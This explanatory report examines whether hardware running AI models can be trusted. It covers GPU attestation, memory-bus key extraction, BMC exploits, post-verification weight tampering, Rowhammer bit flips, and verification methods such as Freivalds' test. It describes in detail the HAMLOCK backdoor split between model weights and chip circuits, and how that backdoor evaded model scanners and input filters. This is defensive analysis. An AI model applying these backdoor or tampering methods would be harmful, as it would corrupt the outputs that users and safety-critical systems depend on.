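NVIDIA runs a service that does this for its customers. According to NVIDIA, the service compares signed reports from the GPU and the server's CPU with a manifest of known-good values. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains why the CPU matters. The carmaker's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, an encrypted part of memory that the server's operating system can't read or alter. An encrypted link extends this protection to the GPU, which releases the link's keys only after the checks succeed. The carmaker can then send its secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model. If someone has altered the GPU's firmware, the check should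 fail, leaving the model encrypted.

NVIDIA supplies the GPU's key, the certificate, the reference values and the service that compares them. The carmaker could do the comparison itself, since NVIDIA publishes its certificates through a web service, but it would still depend on NVIDIA having issued them correctly.

### Genuine keys in altered chips

A valid report is good evidence that the GPU holds a genuine key and started with firmware that NVIDIA published, though that firmware may still have flaws. The report doesn't cover the circuits that do the arithmetic. A foundry could add a trojan like the one by Warnecke and colleagues, which replaces 30 weights on their way into the chip. NVIDIA certifies the GPU's key after the foundry has produced the chip, so the altered GPU would still get a genuine certificate. Its firmware would also be genuine, so the GPU would pass every check in the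 table.

The root of trust is itself a circuit, and chip makers usually keep its design secret. Caliptra is an open alternative that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched in 2022 for data-centre chips. Its RTL and firmware are public, so anyone can search them for flaws or trojans, and different chip makers can build the same block into their products. It ties the device's keys to its firmware, roughly as follows:

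$$s_{i+1}=\text{HMAC}(s_i,\,m_i)$$

HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret as input. The chip uses it to combine its fused secret $s_0$ with the measurement of the first firmware stage, then calculates that stage's signing key from the result, $s_1$. Altered firmware gets a different key, so it can't sign as the original.

Somebody at the factory could copy the secret $s_0$ while programming the chip. Caliptra therefore lets the owner burn more random bits into the chip after delivery. One of the device's identity keys depends on both $s_0$ and these bits, so a copy of $s_0$ alone isn't enough to reproduce that key.

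Publishing the design doesn't prove that a given chip contains it. The carmaker would still have to look inside the chip, though imaging only the Caliptra block would take much less time than imaging a whole GPU. Finding that block clean wouldn't rule out a trojan elsewhere on the chip.

### Attestation keys extracted for under $1,000

Attestation fails if an attacker can extract the chip's private key. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted this key from Intel server processors by tapping the wires between the CPU and its memory. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

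The CPU encrypts its memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Someone who records the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Chuang and colleagues recovered an attestation key from the repeats during a single signature, on a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign reports for programs that ran without protection.

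Researchers presented a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own, without needing to extract a key from a GPU. A verifier can't prevent this by sending a new random number, because an attacker can forward the number to the other computer and return that computer's answer. The CPU's report is supposed to tie the GPU to the right server, but the researchers could forge it.

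Both CPU makers responded in October 2025. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained its earlier position that the protection doesn't cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD gave the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) for planning no fix for its processors, which Chuang and colleagues had also attacked. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that a software update can't change how its current CPUs encrypt memory.

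This position is reasonable if the customer trusts whoever has the server. But many customers use attestation so that they don't have to trust a data centre's operator, who would have plenty of time to attach the equipment. A carmaker with its own locked data centre is in less danger. Someone who had its server for a few days during shipping could extract the CPU's key, but would also have to trick the carmaker into sending its model to a different machine.

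Some attacks don't need physical access to the memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor, derives its attestation keys. An attacker with that secret should be able to sign as if the processor were running newer firmware than it is.

Chip makers are adding protection against some physical attacks. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) describes a line of chips that combine ordinary processors, AI circuits and reconfigurable logic. A second die with sensors covers the whole back of each chip, and the chip won't start if someone removes the die or tampers with it. AMD has also improved detection of sudden voltage changes, which attackers use to make a chip skip a check. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first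 half of 2028.

These chips are not data-centre GPUs, and a shield on the back of a chip doesn't protect the memory wires that Chuang and colleagues tapped. The shield would probably also block the infrared light that Huang's inspection method uses, so the carmaker would lose one way of checking the chip for itself.

### The controller that never switches off

Besides its CPUs and GPUs, the server contains other computers, including the baseboard management controller (BMC). The BMC lets administrators restart the server, change its settings and update its firmware remotely, even when the server is off. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) explains that a BMC has its own firmware, operating system and network address.

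NVIDIA's security team examined BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits, all found without the source code. One flaw allowed an attacker to run code before logging in. The firmware also stored encrypted passwords next to the keys that decrypt them, and lacked several standard modern protections against memory errors.

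From the BMC, the team took control of the server's main operating system without a password. The team could also write to the memory that holds the server's start-up settings and turn off Secure Boot, which checks the signatures on software as the server starts. Reinstalling the operating system wouldn't remove an attacker from the BMC, because the BMC runs separately.

The team gave AMI the details so that it could fix the flaws. NVIDIA advises customers to keep BMCs on a separate network, install updates quickly, log changes to firmware and settings, and ask suppliers how they build and test the firmware. But finding 18 flaws in one firmware package suggests that others remain. In August 2026, TechSpot reported that controller flaws left thousands of server motherboards open to attack.

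A GPU's report doesn't cover the BMC, so the carmaker needs separate measurements of the BMC, the network cards and every other part with firmware. If a part has no root of trust, a separate security chip can measure its firmware before the part starts. The carmaker can't rely on the version number a BMC reports, because an attacker who has compromised the BMC controls what it reports.

### Changing a model after the checks

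In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated what an attacker could do with such access. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes the result as a compromise that could affect a model's reasoning while remaining undetected by ordinary security tools. Lyngaas's report about chatbots giving dangerous answers was based on this research, which didn't involve a hardware trojan.

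The attack comes after verification. The carmaker checks the model file's signature and loads the weights into memory as ordinary data, which sufficiently privileged software or firmware can change. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) reports that the researchers altered a model's weights in one example. The file on disk stays the same, so checking its hash again would not reveal the change. Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026) gives examples from Eclypsium's report of what a subtle change might do, such as making a model more likely to write code that skips security checks or relies on an unsafe package. Geller describes the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target.

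Eclypsium has a commercial interest in this finding. Its *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* recommends the company's own product to data centres that want to check NVIDIA servers, and the company announced in a press release (Eclypsium, 2025) that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups. NVIDIA's involvement therefore isn't fully independent confirmation. Still, nobody disputes that software with full control of a computer can change what is in its memory. How easily an attacker can get that control is still an open question, but NVIDIA's BMC study suggests that it isn't always hard.

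A confidential virtual machine should block tampering by the host's operating system, because the host can't alter the protected memory. It protects less against an attacker who is already inside the virtual machine. The carmaker could also recalculate the hash of the weights while the model is running. An H100 can read its 80 gigabytes of memory in about 24 milliseconds at full speed, so an occasional check would take little time. But the hashing program would have to run somewhere the attacker doesn't control, and an attacker who knew the schedule could restore the original weights before each check.

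### Counterfeit and re-marked chips

A dishonest seller may deliver the wrong chip. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, warns that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. Some counterfeiters sand off a chip's markings and print on the markings of a more expensive model. Others take used chips from scrapped circuit boards and sell them as new.

Inspectors first check the outside of the chip for signs that it has been re-marked or used before. A solvent may dissolve a fresh coating over the old markings, and a microscope can show scratches from sanding or traces of old solder. Inspectors also use X-rays to compare the size of the die and its connections to the package with those of a genuine part. They can also open a few samples and read the maker's marks on the silicon.

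For GPUs, a speed test may be more useful than an X-ray. The dies of NVIDIA's H100 and its predecessor, the A100, measure 814 and 826 square millimetres, a difference of 1.5% that is easy to miss on an X-ray. But the H100's matrix circuits can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 312 trillion for the A100's, so a test lasting a few seconds would distinguish them.

Attestation would also expose an A100 sold as an H100, because the chip couldn't sign with a key that NVIDIA had certified for an H100. A worn-out H100 sold as new would still pass, since its key is genuine. To detect one, the carmaker could ask NVIDIA when it first sold the GPU with that serial number, or check whether the transistors have slowed with age.

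Most well-documented cases of counterfeiting involve parts cheaper than accelerators. In 2012, a US Senate investigation reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in the military supply chain over two years, involving more than a million parts. One supplier, VisionTech Components in Florida, had imported counterfeit chips from China and Hong Kong and sold some of them for military use. A court sentenced its administrator to 38 months in prison in 2011. In 2018, the developers of GPU-Z, a free diagnostic program, added a warning for counterfeit graphics cards that used an old NVIDIA chip and firmware altered to display the name of a newer one.

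Counterfeiters sometimes defeat start-up checks too. In 2020, the security company F-Secure examined two counterfeit Cisco network switches that had failed after a software update. Both bypassed the checks meant to stop them from running Cisco's software, one of them through a flaw in the start-up code. F-Secure found no backdoor in either switch, but an attacker could have used the same flaw to add one.

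### Checking where a chip is

A chip's key can also help show where the chip is, which matters for the Chip Security Act, a US bill on tracking export-restricted AI chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Act, lists the bill's main sponsors as Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster in the House, and Republican Tom Cotton in the Senate.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on December 8, 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Chip Security Act is included in the bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days.

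Earlier versions of the Chip Security Act didn't require every chip to report its location. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic inspections, certification by a US company that controls the chips, signals exchanged with a trusted server, and other methods that the Commerce Department might approve. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March 2026 version left the choice to the department and gave it up to a year to impose the requirement. That version also called for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so a smuggler who knew the schedule could put the chips back in time for each one.

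Checking location by signal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the answer takes a time $t$, the chip's distance from the server is at most

$$d\le\frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A GPU that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds is no more than 300 kilometres away. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, an answer would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network can delay a chip that is where it should be.

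The method also depends on the key staying in the chip. If a smuggler extracted it, a small computer in Singapore could answer for the GPU while the GPU ran in China. Chuang and colleagues extracted CPU keys, not GPU keys, but their attack shows why an exporter can't assume that a key will stay secret once someone else has the chip.

Supporters say the government needs location checks because smuggling is already happening. FDD Action cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, a generation of NVIDIA GPUs that the US bans from sale to China. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* notes that the bill would also require chip makers to report possible diversions. A location check could show the maker which chips are missing, but people would still have to go and recover them.

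The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment.

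Opponents also worry that the feature would give attackers a new way in. The firmware would have to answer messages from outside, and a flaw in that code could affect every GPU that runs it. Data centres that keep their GPUs off the internet would need to open a connection or pass the messages through another machine. Foreign customers may also distrust the feature, as China's questions about the H20 suggest.

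How serious this is depends on what the firmware can do. Signing a random number is a small addition to attestation, which many of these GPUs already support, and the code doesn't need access to the customer's model or data. A remote shutdown command, which location checks don't need, would be far more dangerous, because anyone who stole the key that authorises it could switch off GPUs around the world.

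Location checks can also make attestation more reliable. Chuang and colleagues report that, after they disclosed their attack, some services began to check that a CPU was in a secure data centre before trusting its reports. Some are also drawing up lists of individual CPUs in places they trust, so that a key extracted from any other CPU is useless to an attacker.

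## Can a computation be checked without trusting the chip?

A valid attestation report doesn't show that a GPU's calculations are right, but the carmaker can check the results directly. Such checks can expose trojans, as well as errors that attackers or manufacturing defects cause in chips with a sound design.

### Flipped bits in GPU memory

An attacker who shares a GPU with the carmaker may be able to alter the carmaker's model with Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way on a discrete NVIDIA GPU, an RTX A6000. They flipped only eight bits in the four memory banks they tested, but a single flip could ruin an image classifier. One flip cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, about the same as guessing at random among its 1,000 labels.

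That flip hit the top bit of a weight's exponent. In the 16-bit format the network used, changing this bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Flips in the less significant bits did almost nothing.

Four stronger attacks followed in 2026. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues flipped bits in 16 of 17 A6000 cards, but in none of eight cards from the next generation. Their attack also let an ordinary program read and write all of the host computer's memory. Schneier (2026) reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that GeForge flipped 1,171 bits in an RTX 3060 and 202 in an A6000. Wan notes in *GeForge* that one suitable flip is enough to take over the GPU's memory.

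In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this kind of access to change one branch instruction in NVIDIA's matrix arithmetic library while the library was in GPU memory. This cut the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to zero. The weights didn't change, so a hash of the weights in memory would still have matched.

All these attacks worked only if the owner had left error-correcting memory (ECC) switched off, as many do. ECC stores check bits with the data. On these cards, it can correct one flipped bit in a 16-byte group and detect two, but it may mistake three flipped bits for a single error elsewhere and change the wrong bit. ECC takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in the GPUHammer tests.

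Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, overcame ECC by flipping far more bits. With ECC off, they flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer, so some groups of bits had two or three flips. With ECC on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error stopped every program on the card until someone reset the card. They also gained full control of the host computer. NVIDIA issued a security notice on August 21, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a network of research computers, advises owners to switch ECC on but not to treat it as a complete defence.

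The published bit flips are all in GDDR6 memory on cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation. Lin and colleagues found none in the GDDR6X cards or newer GDDR6 cards they tested. They also found none in the A100 or A30, which use HBM, the stacked memory found in data-centre GPUs such as the carmaker's H100s. But these tests covered only certain access patterns, and the error correction built into the A100's memory could have hidden single flips.

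### Chips that silently miscalculate

ECC protects stored data but not the circuits that add and multiply. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) explains that faults in unprotected circuits can produce wrong results without any error signal, a problem engineers call silent data corruption.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about one in every 1,000 chips in Google's data centres silently produces wrong results because of manufacturing defects. Meta (2025) gives a similar figure of about one fault per thousand devices. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would contain about 16 faulty ones. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the faults that Meta had to fix when it began training on AMD GPUs, so the problem isn't limited to one maker.

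Defective chips that reach buyers have passed their makers' tests, and most pass the buyers' tests too. For one type of server at Google, tests before deployment found only 12% of the machines with defective chips. A defective chip may work correctly for weeks. When Mitra and colleagues checked training runs on AI accelerators known to be defective, the median rate was about one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checking.

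Large training runs use so many chips that such errors become routine. Google's Gemini team estimated that silent corruption could affect its training every one to two weeks, according to *TrainSDC* (2026). Meta reported six cases in 54 days of training on 16,000 H100s, according to Lockwood's *silent data corruption*. These figures probably exclude errors too small to notice.

Developers can watch for sudden jumps in the training loss and repeat the affected step. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flagged suspicious weight updates and recalculated the latest step, which limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. But *TrainSDC* points out that a large immediate error can fade, while a smaller one can do more harm by biasing later updates. To avoid detection, a saboteur would choose errors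 that don't make the loss jump.

### Checksums for matrix products

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and a checker can verify a product with much less work than it takes to calculate. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of $A$ add up to (4, 6). Multiplying this row by $B$ gives (62, 72), which must equal the column sums of the product. Similarly, the rows of $B$ add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying $A$ by that column gives 41 and 93, the row sums of the product. If a faulty chip returns 23 instead of 22, the second column adds up to 73 and the first row to 42, so the checker can locate the wrong entry and correct it.

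This works well for accidental errors, which seldom cancel out. A trojan could make them cancel out deliberately by returning

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}20&21\\42&51\end{pmatrix}$$

Every entry is wrong, but all the row and column sums are right.

### Freivalds' test

In 1977, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that a trojan can't prepare for. The checker picks a random vector $r$ after the chip has returned $C$, and compares

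$$A(Br)\quad\text{with}\quad Cr$$

With $r$ = (3, 5), the first is (167, 379) and the second, for the false product above, is (165, 381), so the test detects the error. Checking the row sums is the same test with $r$ fixed at (1, 1), which the attacker knows in advance.

Suppose $C$ is wrong, so that $D = AB - C$ has at least one non-zero entry, $d_{ij}$. The test misses the error only if $Dr = 0$, which requires

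$$d_{i1}r_1+d_{i2}r_2+\dots+d_{in}r_n=0$$

Once the other numbers in $r$ are fixed, at most one value of $r_j$ satisfies this. If the checker draws each number from $q$ equally likely values, the chance of missing the error is therefore at most $1/q$. *Maverick* (2026) gives the same bound for arithmetic in a finite field, where $q$ is the number of elements in the field. If $r$ contains only zeros and ones, a single test has up to a one-in-two chance of missing the error, but the chance that 20 independent tests all miss it is less than one in a million.

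Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the ordinary way takes $n^3$ multiplications. The test takes only $3n^2$, because it multiplies three matrices by a vector. For $n$ = 4096,

$$\frac{3n^2}{n^3}=\frac{3}{4096}\approx\frac{1}{1365}$$

The saving in time is smaller. An H100 can calculate this product in about 0.14 milliseconds at full speed. A trusted CPU that reads memory at 300 gigabytes a second couldn't keep up, because it would need about 0.34 milliseconds just to read the three matrices in a 16-bit format. It could keep up for $n$ = 16,384, where the product takes 8.9 milliseconds and the reading takes 5.4. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured the test on three kinds of chip and found that its relative overhead fell as matrices grew. The overhead was higher with 16-bit numbers, because the circuits that speed up large matrix products are less efficient at the narrow products in the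 test.

The test saves nothing for a single matrix-vector product, since checking it takes as much work as repeating it. This is the main operation when a language model writes one token at a time for one user. *Slalom* (2018) gets around the problem by using the fact that the weights $W$ stay the same. The checker picks a secret vector $s$ and calculates $Ws$ once. For each later input $x$ and claimed output $y$, it compares

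$$x\cdot(Ws)\quad\text{with}\quad y\cdot s$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. Reusing $s$ for a million checks multiplies the error bound by at most a million, so a bound of one in two billion becomes one in 2,000. Throughout, $s$ must be kept secret from the chip.

This test would catch the weight-replacing trojan by Warnecke and colleagues, as long as the checker calculates $Ws$ from an unaltered copy of the weights. But the test covers only the matrix products, so the checker has to perform the other steps itself, or a trojan could tamper with them.

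### What rounding does to the test

With ordinary floating-point numbers, $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ differ slightly even if the chip works correctly. The checker has to allow some difference, and a trojan can hide small changes within that allowance.

Suppose the entries of $C$ are around 1 and the chip rounds them to bfloat16, with a typical error of 0.002. If $r$ consists of random ones and minus ones, the 4,096 rounding errors in a row typically add up to

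$$0.002\times\sqrt{4096}\approx 0.13$$

With 4,096 rows to check, the checker has to allow about five times this much, or 0.64, to avoid frequent false alarms. A trojan could then change one entry by a fifth of its value and almost always escape detection. Repeating the test helps little against such a small change. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) calculates that $k$ tests all miss an error with probability $p^k$, but $p$, the chance that one test misses it, depends on the size of the error and the precision of the arithmetic.

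Whole numbers avoid the problem. If a network uses 8-bit integers, a sum of 4,096 products is at most about 67 million, which fits easily into 32 bits without rounding. The exact bound therefore applies if the checker receives the sums before the chip converts them back to 8 bits.

### Re-running a sample on another maker's chip

The carmaker can also check whole answers by running some of its work again on a different chip. The second chip should come from another maker, because two copies of the same chip may contain the same trojan and give the same wrong answer. If the carmaker re-runs a random share $s$ of its work, and the first chip gives $m$ wrong answers, the chance of sampling at least one of them is

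$$1-(1-s)^m$$

If 1% of the work is sampled, the chance of catching at least one wrong answer is 63% when the chip gives 100 of them and 95% when it gives 300. Sampling adds only about 1% to the computing, but the carmaker learns of the problem after the chip has given many wrong answers. That may be acceptable for a service that sorts photographs, but not for a car that has to stop at a junction. There, a second chip would have to check every answer in time.

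The sample must come from live inputs, because a set of test photographs probably doesn't contain the trigger. The carmaker should also choose the sample after the first chip has answered, so that a trojan can't switch off just for the answers that will be checked. The carmaker has to keep the input, the output and any random numbers the program used for each computation it might re-run.

Mitra and colleagues did something similar when they added checks to thousands of training jobs, covering 1% of the running time. Their results also show that sampling is slow to catch rare errors. If a defective accelerator makes one error per 1,100 hours of checking and the operator checks 1% of its work, catching that chip takes about 12 years on average. Sampling is much better at finding a trojan that attackers use often.

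Chips from two makers also round differently, so they can give different answers without tampering. The carmaker can measure the normal differences by running thousands of ordinary photographs on several chips of each type. Suppose the gap between the logits for "stop" and "speed limit" typically differs by 0.01 between the two types. If the first chip prefers "speed limit" by 0.01 and the second prefers "stop" by 0.01, rounding is a plausible cause, but not if the second prefers "stop" by 5. A third type of chip, or a slow calculation at high precision, can then show which of the two is wrong.

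For language models, the second chip should read the first chip's text and calculate the logits for each token, given the same preceding words. Comparing the finished texts doesn't work well, because a near-tie between two tokens can change a word, and everything after it may then differ. Reading the text is also faster than generating it, because the chip can process all the tokens at once.

A large difference in the final logits could also come from a backdoor in the weights that exploits rounding. The carmaker can distinguish this from a trojan by running each layer separately on both chips with the same input. A trojan that alters a result should cause a large error in one layer, whereas a rounding backdoor starts with a tiny difference that later layers amplify.

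### Proofs of inference

Suppose the contractor runs the classifier on its own machines and won't reveal the weights. It can publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it can then send a proof that the answer follows from those weights and the carmaker's photograph. The carmaker can check the proof on its own computer without trusting the contractor's chip.

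To produce a proof, the contractor turns the calculation into a large system of equations, which the carmaker checks all at once at randomly chosen points. Matrix products would require an enormous number of equations, so *VeriML* (2019) puts Freivalds' test inside the proof, which reduces the multiplications the proof must cover from about $n^3$ to $n^2$. Steps such as setting negative numbers to zero are awkward to express as equations and need separate methods.

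Proving that a calculation was done correctly still takes far longer than doing it. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025) tested its method on a network with about 10,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. Producing the proof took 230 milliseconds and checking it took 154. An ordinary computer can run such a network in well under a millisecond, so anyone who has the weights could check the result faster by repeating the calculation.

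Other systems handle larger models. In 2025, zkGPT produced a proof for GPT-2, an early language model, in under 25 seconds. In 2024, zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, a contractor could prove a few disputed answers but not every answer from a busy service.

A proof would expose a trojan that changes an answer, because the false answer wouldn't satisfy the equations. But like re-running the classifier on another chip, it wouldn't expose a backdoor in the weights.

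### Records of a training run

A contractor could also prove that it trained the classifier as agreed, but training repeats the calculation many thousands of times. Kaizen, a proof system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove.

A cheaper option is to keep records and re-run parts of the training. The contractor saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the order of the training examples and the random numbers used. As training proceeds, it sends the carmaker a hash of each saved state, so that the contractor can't rewrite the record later. The carmaker then picks some intervals, repeats the training from the saved state at the start of each, and compares the result with the next saved state.

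A large company can afford the storage. Each saved state of a model with 13 billion weights takes up about 156 gigabytes, if it includes every weight and the two running averages that the training program keeps for each weight, at 32 bits per number. A thousand saved states take up about 156 terabytes.

However, a contractor may need to tamper with only a small part of the run. If the contractor altered one interval out of 1,000 and the carmaker re-ran ten at random, the carmaker would have a 1% chance of finding the altered one. For a 95% chance, the carmaker would have to re-run 950 intervals.

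These checks can run on the same type of chip as the original training or on a different type, and each option has a drawback. Lockwood reports that Google made its training deterministic so that it could replay steps after a suspected silent error. An exact replay on the same type of chip would detect even small changes to the weights, but a trojan in every chip of that type could produce the same false result each time. A different type of chip avoids this problem but rounds differently, so the carmaker has to accept small differences between the saved weights and its own. On either type of chip, a replay uses the recorded training data, so if the contractor poisoned the photographs, the replay would reproduce the backdoor and match the record.

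## What is missed when each layer is checked separately?

Suppose the carmaker wants a cheap, low-power chip and sends its classifier to a company that builds custom accelerators. One team checks the model and another checks the chip. A company that controls both the model and the chip can split a backdoor between them, so that the model on its own never gives a wrong answer and the chip works normally with other models.

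### A backdoor in two parts

Amgain and colleagues presented an attack of this kind, HAMLOCK, at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. The attacker changes the weights of one to three units in the model so that their activations become unusually high when a small square appears in the image. The model still labels the image correctly. On the chip, one small circuit monitors those activations, and when all cross a threshold, a second circuit raises the logit for the attacker's chosen label. The classifier would label a stop sign with a square sticker "stop" in software but "speed limit" on the altered chip.

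The circuits can be tiny because the model itself recognises the trigger. The trojan by Warnecke and colleagues had to store 30 replacement weights, but HAMLOCK only reads a few bits of each activation and adds a fixed number to one logit.

Amgain and colleagues tested HAMLOCK on four sets of images, including the German traffic signs, with a trigger of three by three pixels.

| Images | Clean accuracy lost (percentage points) | Success with one unit | Success with three units |
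|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0–0.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.1–1.0 | 100% | 97% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.2–1.8 | 100% | 94–96% |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 0.8–2.8 | 100% | 93–97% |

Without the trojan, the altered models gave the attacker's label on at most 0.6% of triggered images.

The chip can also require a combination of conditions before the trojan acts. In a small experiment with squares in two corners of the image, the trojan always acted when both squares were present and never when only one was. A counter could keep it dormant until a car had driven a certain distance, and the failure would then look like wear.

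### Why model scanners pass it

Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small patch that changes the model's answer, flagged none of the altered models, and neither did MNTD, a detector trained on other clean and backdoored models. The trigger doesn't change the model's answer, so Neural Cleanse had no such patch to find. But both detectors also missed DFBA, an ordinary backdoor that Amgain and colleagues used for comparison, so we can't conclude much from this result about whether splitting the backdoor helped.

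IBD-PSC and TED, two filters that use the model's internals to screen incoming images, give better evidence. They detected images with DFBA's trigger with AUCs between 0.89 and 1.00. For HAMLOCK, the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.51, about the same as guessing. These tests used the model without the trojan, so it still gave correct answers for the triggered images.

After retraining and pruning, the one-unit version still worked every time, and the three-unit version worked at least 89.5% of the time. Even training on triggered images with correct labels didn't help, because the model already labelled them correctly and there was no error to correct.

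Amgain and colleagues also tested the assembled system, in which the altered model ran with the trojan and gave wrong answers. They used only two filters, the image-blending STRIP and BBCaL, both of which need only inputs and outputs. The AUCs ranged from 0.37 to 0.60 for HAMLOCK and from 0.40 to 0.63 for DFBA, the ordinary backdoor, so the filters couldn't reliably detect either one. A better test might still have found HAMLOCK.

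### Is the circuit undetectable?

Amgain and colleagues call the trojan undetectable, but they ran no hardware detection experiments. They argue that logic tests would almost never produce the internal values that activate it. They also argue that normal variation between chips would hide its size and power use, but their own estimates, from design software for a 45-nanometre process, support this for only some of the chips.

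| Accelerator built for | Area added, one unit / three units | Power added, one unit / three units |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.08% / 0.10% | 1.14% / 3.39% |
| LeNet | 0.05% / 0.06% | 0.02% / 0.05% |
| ResNet-18 | less than 0.01% / less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% / 0.01% |

The trojan is the same size on all three chips, at most 100 square micrometres, so the share of the area it takes up depends on the size of the accelerator. The overhead of "as low as 0.01%" in the paper's summary is the best case.

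By the rule of thumb from Dubrova and colleagues, the trojans in the VGG-16 and LeNet accelerators are near the limit of what side-channel measurements can detect, and the one in the ResNet-18 accelerator is well below it. Averaging power measurements over many chips might make the trojans easier to detect. If the power use of clean VGG-16 chips varied by 2%, a rise of 3.39% wouldn't make one chip stand out. But the average of 100 chips would vary by only about 0.2% if their differences were independent, so the same rise would show. The carmaker would still need a trusted figure for clean chips to compare with.

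A microscope could reveal much smaller changes. Puschner and colleagues found every added cell in their test, and HAMLOCK's comparators would need more than one added cell. Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's developers, said in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* that an effective defence could combine checking the manufactured silicon with monitoring the model's internal behaviour in use.

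The attacker also needs a lot of access. Amgain and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the weights, controls the chip's design or manufacture, and knows which circuit calculates which unit. They exclude commercial GPUs and CPUs and consider only custom chips for devices such as cars and cameras. If an accelerator runs many different models, the attacker must also make the compiler send the altered units to the infected circuits. Amgain and colleagues expect this to be easy for a manufacturer that supplies the compiler. A customer that compiled its own model with other software might unknowingly send the altered units to different circuits.

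### HAMLOCK against each kind of check

| Check | What it could reveal | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data | Nothing | The attacker edits the weights after training and adds no poisoned examples |
| Scan the weights for a backdoor | Probably nothing | The model labels triggered images correctly |
| Compare the weights with a trusted copy | The altered units | The carmaker has the original, but must also get the manufacturer's version back |
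| Inspect the chip's design | Both circuits, if the design house added them | One signal almost never switches, and inner activations affect the logits by an extra route |
| Measure the finished chip | Extra power use, on some chips | The trojan is a larger share of a small accelerator |
| Photograph the finished chip | Added cells, if the foundry added them | The chip no longer matches its layout |
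| Attestation | Nothing | The key, firmware and settings can all be genuine |
| Re-run answers on a second chip | A wrong answer, if the trigger appears in a checked image | The altered model answers correctly on a chip without the trojan |

If a model has an ordinary backdoor, a second chip would repeat its wrong answer, but under a HAMLOCK attack the second chip gives the right one. This property hides HAMLOCK from model scanners but makes it easier to catch by comparing the two chips' answers.

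When checking the design, an engineer could set a rule that only the last layer's results may reach the logits, and test it with information-flow tracking. HAMLOCK would probably break this rule on a chip built for one network. The rule is harder to write for a shared accelerator because the same circuits calculate every layer.

### Testing the model and chip together

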